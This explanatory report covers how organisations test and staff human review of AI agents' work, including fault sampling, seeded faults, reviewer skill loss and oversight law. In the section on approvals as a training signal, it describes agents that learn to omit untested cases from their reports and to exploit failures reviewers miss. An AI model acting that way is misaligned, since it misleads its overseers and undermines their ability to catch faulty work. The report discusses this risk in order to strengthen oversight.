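Planted faults measure how well people review, but not how many faults are in work that goes out unread. To estimate that, the shop has to read a random sample. It already reviews five of its 62 low-risk changes a day, or 300 of 3,720 over 60 working days.

If reviewers find no faults in the 300, the fault rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare faults. If 1% of the changes were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, or 37 of the 3,720 changes. After the first week, with 25 changes sampled, the same calculation would have given an upper limit of about 12%.

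This assumes that reviewers catch every fault in the sample. If they don't, the upper limit is

3 ÷ (n × catch rate)

where n is the number of changes sampled. The chance of finding no faults is (1 − fault rate × catch rate)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × fault rate × catch rate is about 3. If reviewers catch only half of the faults, the limit doubles to 2%, or 74 changes. At the 70% catch rate from the seeds, it is about 1.4%, or 53 changes.

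The formula applies only when reviewers find no faults. If they find one, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the limit for 300 perfectly reviewed changes is about 1.6%. Software should choose the sample, because people may pick the shortest changes.

A 1% limit may be good enough for spelling mistakes but not for changes in the wrong risk tier. Even if none of the 300 sampled changes is high-risk, as many as 37 of the 3,720 could be, and one misclassified payment change could do more harm than all the spelling mistakes together. To find such changes, the shop would do better to search the low tier for anything that affects payments, logins or customers' data than to enlarge the random sample.

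### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge people's performance. Some airports already reward or penalise baggage screeners according to their projection scores. But in the last six months of Buser and colleagues' study, about 82% of screeners had not seen enough projections for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8.

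Reviewers may also try to improve the measurement at the expense of the job, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the organisation rewards long reviews, they can leave the page open while they do something else. If it rewards catching seeded faults, they may learn to recognise those faults or warn one another about them, and the score will rise while real faults still get through.

The shop can reduce both problems by agreeing with reviewers in advance on how the results will be used. It could show each reviewer's results only to that reviewer, give managers the team's total, and keep both out of pay and promotion decisions. This removes most of the reason to cheat. It also makes a persistently careless reviewer harder to identify, but the shop has too few seeds to do that fairly anyway.

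### Approvals as a training signal

AI companies commonly train models on people's judgements of their output, and some evaluate agents partly by whether users approve of the result. This works badly if approval doesn't reliably reflect quality. Suppose reviewers approve a code change 80% of the time when the agent's description mentions an untested case, and 95% of the time when the description leaves it out. If training counts each approval as a success, it will favour leaving the case out, although the code is the same and the reviewer knows less about it.

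Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a feedback loop without anyone intending it. Tired reviewers approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training makes the agent produce more of it, and later reviewers have less reason to look closely. An agent could also learn which failures people rarely notice. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure such a loop in any real agent, but they cite evidence that users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily.

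The shop could have the same problem even if it doesn't train a model. If it chooses between two agents, or two sets of standing instructions, by comparing approval rates, it may pick the one whose faults are harder to see. Mitchell and colleagues say developers should train on approvals only if they check those approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. The shop could compare its agents on faults discovered after release and on a sample that a second person has reviewed in depth. It should keep seeded changes out of any training data, because training on an approved seed would reward the agent for faulty work.

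### When to act

The shop should set its thresholds before it sees the results, so that nobody can explain away a bad score afterwards. These would suit a team that has been catching about 70% of seeds:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The team misses a seed that would have exposed customers' data or money | Find out why, and have a second person re-read recent changes to the same part of the code |
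| The team catches 22 or fewer of 40 seeds | Treat the fall as real and reduce the number of changes that agents submit until the catch rate recovers |
| The team catches 36 or more of 40 seeds | Replace the easiest seeds before concluding that review has improved |

If the team's true catch rate is still 70%, it has about a 3% chance of catching 22 or fewer seeds. If the true rate has fallen to 50%, that chance is about 79%. The shop should apply this threshold once every eight weeks, because checking a running total every day would produce more false alarms. The threshold for easy seeds follows Buser and colleagues' advice to replace more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

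How to fix a low catch rate depends on which seeded faults people missed. If the misses were mainly in long changes, the shop should make changes smaller. If they came late in the day, it should schedule breaks or rotate people to other work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. European airport rules often require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. The shop could use similar training when the whole team misses a type of fault, without singling anyone out.

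While the catch rate is low, the shop should also stop moving work into lower risk tiers. Its earlier rule allowed a kind of change to move down after 100 full reviews in which reviewers found no harmful fault. After that result, the rate of harmful faults could be as high as about 3% if reviewers catch every fault, or 6% if they catch only half.

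## Choosing reviewers and meeting legal duties

Retraining can help a reviewer who missed a fault because they didn't know what to look for, but it does little for one who had four minutes per change or would have lost a bonus by delaying the release. An organisation therefore has to choose suitable reviewers and give them working conditions that let them do the job.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer should know the work well enough to do it themselves. For the shop's payment code, the reviewer should be a developer who has written payment code, even if a more senior colleague has more free time. Before the shop lets someone review high-risk changes, it can ask them to find a few past faults in the payment code.

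Reviewers also need time set aside for review. If developers review only after finishing their own tasks, the shop's three hours of review a day will shrink whenever a deadline approaches. The shop could put those hours in the calendar and allow for them when it promises new features.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it, and that employers remove targets that discourage careful review. The developer who launched an agent usually wants its work released, so a colleague is a better reviewer. But the colleague isn't independent either if the whole team's bonus depends on how many features it ships. Someone who works alone can't separate the roles and has to rely more on tests and limiting what the agent can do.

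Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to reject a change and to pause an agent that keeps producing bad ones. A manager may have a good reason to overrule the reviewer, but should do it under their own name, so that the record doesn't show an approval the reviewer never gave. The way managers treated past refusals is a better guide to a reviewer's authority than the job description. If a manager criticised the last person who paused an agent, the next reviewer will probably hesitate to pause one.

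### How automation removes practice

A well-chosen reviewer may become less suitable over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but the person's skill fades because they no longer do the work themselves. The failures also tend to be unusual, so handling them may take more skill than the routine work did.

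Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, and that later supervisors would lack that experience. The shop's reviewers learned to spot a missing ownership check by writing such checks and sometimes forgetting them. A new developer who only reviews agents' code may never learn this way. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

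The argument applies less strongly to code review than to running a plant. A reviewer can look things up and doesn't have to take over within seconds, and reading code is itself practice. But the skills reviewers use may be the ones that fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with the automation switched off. Their physical control of the aircraft had mostly held up, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument.

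### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known recent test of skill loss comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

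| Period | AI used in the examination | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in examinations without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Skill loss would produce such a fall, but the study was observational, and two features of the data suggest that something else may have contributed. The centres carried out 74% more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Detection with AI was also lower than detection without it in the first period, although randomised trials usually find that this kind of AI raises detection. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as a change in the patients, had made adenomas harder to find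 in everyone.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have picked up a habit of waiting for the AI's mark, which would be easier to reverse. A stronger replication would follow the same doctors for longer, keep their workload steady, and test whether a period without AI restores their performance.

Developers may instead fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill a reviewer needs most. The experiment measured learning over a single session, so the gap might narrow with longer use.

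### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents take over more of the work, users weigh evidence and solve problems less often. They gradually lose those skills and their sense of what the agents are doing, so they rely more on shortcuts when they approve the work. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because users have even less reason to get involved.

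A tired reviewer may recover after a break, but one who has lost the skill has to practise it. The table lists the proposals on scheduling and practice, with the most relevant evidence for each.

| Proposal | What the organisation would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | End long review sessions before attention fades | In Mackworth's wartime research, a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in attention |
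| Rotation | Move people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it | A laboratory experiment found that a short return to manual work improved later monitoring |
| Shifts | Share long or high-stakes jobs among several people | Follows from research on fatigue |
| Unassisted practice | Have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI | Follows from research on skill loss |

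The rotation experiment, *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), found that people who briefly took a task back from a simulated aircraft's automation later caught more of the automation's failures. Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of their proposals on people supervising agents, and they call for others to do so. Breaks and rotation are easy enough to try in the meantime, and they don't depend on reviewers noticing that their own judgement has worsened.

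Unassisted practice takes up more review time. If each of the shop's six reviewers gave up one three-hour review session a fortnight to write code without AI, the team would lose 10% of its review time. Utilisation would rise from 80% to nearly 90%, which is manageable but leaves less room to cover illness. The reviewers could use these sessions to repair old faults by hand, which would keep up the skills they need for reviewing.

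One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions as part of a plan the user has to keep in mind. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt or researchers can study them. This reply is only partly convincing, because some of its evidence is developers' own accounts, and some comes from a study that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, not their ability to supervise. Adaptation may still solve part of the problem.

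Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs will give reviewers what they need. But they point out that explanations can mislead people and that no interface can make up for an overlong shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Their replies are stronger than the objection, because experiments have found that written explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

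The last objection is that alignment (training AI systems to do what people intend) will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on the approvals of tired reviewers could make agents harder to oversee. They add that even a well-aligned agent may serve users whose needs conflict. Better agents justify less review of low-risk work, but a person would still need to correct a mistaken refusal of benefits.

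### Whether a second reviewer helps

Adding a second reviewer may not guard against the first being tired or out of practice. In Skitka's flight experiment, published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), a second crew member made no difference. Both crew members had the same automated aid, and each could leave the checking to the other.

A second reviewer helps if the two work separately. In the shop's earlier calculation, one careful reviewer caught 80% of faults and two independent ones caught 96%. But if each relaxes because a colleague will also look, and each catches only 60%, together they catch 84%. The shop would then use twice as much reviewer time to catch only four percentage points more than one careful reviewer.

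The shop can make its two reviewers of high-risk work more independent by hiding their verdicts from each other until both are recorded. It could also give them different jobs. For example, one could try to open another customer's invoice while the other compares the code with the original request. They would then be less likely to miss the same fault, and neither could assume that the other had done their part.

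The EU's AI Act requires two separate checks in one narrow case. An organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text, allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

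### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person who works with an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft. Many accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish also examined how automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and how confusing the cockpit had become.

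Responsibility is harder to assign when the person did have some control but their employer had created a job in which people were likely to stop paying attention. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its operators.

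To divide responsibility fairly, organisations should "assign responsibility only where control exists", as Jarmak puts it. The table applies this rule to an approval that leads to harm.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | What reviewers can see, and whether they can stop the agent | A prompt that hides which database a command will reach |
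| Organisation that uses the agent | Permissions, staffing, training and targets | A quota that leaves six seconds per case |
| Reviewer | How they use the time and information they have | Approving a change unread despite having time to read it |

More than one row can apply to the same accident. A reviewer who approved a deletion without reading the prompt shares the blame with an organisation that sent them hundreds of prompts a day. Disciplining only the reviewer would leave the next reviewer with the same number of prompts.

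### What the law requires

The main laws on human oversight cover systems and decisions that affect people's safety or rights, so they wouldn't normally require the shop to have a person review its invoice button. They could apply if the shop used an agent to reject job applicants.

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the providers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting and overriding its output, and stopping it safely. The provider must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since general warnings and training have had limited effects in experiments.

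*Article 26*, in the European Commission's official text, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy association IAPP, warns that many organisations wrongly treat these duties as the vendor's job.

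These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and public benefits. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design is changed significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must support their staff's knowledge of AI, but don't have to guarantee that staff reach a particular level.

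**The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. European data protection authorities have advised that token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check the current text before relying on these exceptions.

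The EU's Court of Justice broadened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Adding a final human reviewer may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22 if that person nearly always accepts the automated result.

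**The UK** replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules apply when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may now make many such decisions, but they must tell the person affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

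In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance called *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be actively and genuinely involved before the decision takes effect and must have authority to change it. The Act requires much less of the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so signing off a decision without reading it could be enough to avoid that classification.

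California defines human involvement most precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. If any of these is missing, the decision counts as automated and the business must meet further duties, such as giving notice.

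The definition is part of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for automated decisions. Significant decisions concern lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare, PYMNTS reports. The act generally doesn't apply to government agencies or nonprofits, according to the agency.

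These laws don't prescribe one standard set of proof. The following records would help to show compliance:

| Rule | Whom it covers | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Tests in which typical users find errors, override the output and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using those systems | Reviewers' qualifications, written authority and workload, plus the system's logs |
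| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations making significant decisions about people | Records showing that reviewers examined the underlying evidence and could change the result, or a valid exception with its safeguards |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations making significant decisions about people | Records of what the reviewer considered before the decision took effect, or working notice and appeal procedures |
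| California regulations | Businesses under the state's privacy act that make the listed decisions | Reviewers' training, the other information they analysed, and their authority to change decisions |

In the UK and California, an organisation avoids some of the duties that apply to automated decisions if it has meaningful human involvement in its decisions. That gives it a reason to claim such involvement even when its reviewers only click "approve". A regulator should therefore ask for evidence of the review beyond the reviewer's sign-off.

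### Green's criticism of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He argued that the policies can also do harm, because the presence of a person makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. Green proposed that an agency should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

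Experience in the UK gives this criticism some support. The ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO dealt with more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective oversight.

The best reply to Green is that a legal duty can change the system as well as the reviewer's job description. A supplier has little commercial reason to build a screen that slows reviewers down and shows them evidence against its product's recommendation. Article 14 gives regulators a basis for demanding such a screen, and Article 26 gives an overworked reviewer grounds to ask for more support.

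Whether this happens depends on what regulators accept as effective oversight. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or explicitly requires anyone to test reviewers with known errors. If regulators accept a named reviewer and a training certificate as sufficient, Green's criticism will apply to the AI Act too. If they ask for test results, the Act could produce much of the evidence Green wants, though not the public review of the agency's plan.

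### A benefit refusal signed in six seconds

Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to check applications. The agent finds regular payments into an applicant's bank account, treats them as undeclared income and drafts a refusal. The payments are loans from the applicant's sister, as a letter in the file explains. An official with 300 refusals to sign that day sees a one-line summary and an "approve" button, and signs after six seconds.

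Six seconds is too short to open the file and read the letter, but the official might have studied the case the day before. Before concluding that the review was nominal, an investigator should check the access records to see whether the official ever opened the file.

In an EU country, Article 22 of the GDPR would probably apply despite the signature, because the official added nothing to the agent's decision. The office would need a law that authorises automated refusals and protects applicants, or another valid exception. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a regulator could also ask the provider why the screen left out the letter, and ask the office how an official with 300 cases could have had the necessary support.

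In the UK, the refusal would probably count as a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. The office would have to tell the applicant about it and let them respond, contest it and reach a person who can intervene. If the claim was for a disability benefit and the agent used health records, the office would also have to meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data.

California's regulations generally wouldn't cover the office, because it is a government agency and the regulations don't list public benefits among the decisions they cover. They could cover a private lender that refused a loan in the same way. The lender's employee would fail the test because they didn't analyse the other relevant information, even if they understood the agent's output and had full authority to reject it.

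Punishing the official would not give the next one time to read the file. Reviewing 300 refusals takes half an hour at six seconds each, but 75 hours at 15 minutes each. To do the longer reviews in a day, the office would need 13 officials who can each review for six hours. If it can't provide that many, it has to issue fewer refusals a day, and it should keep paying existing claimants while their cases wait.
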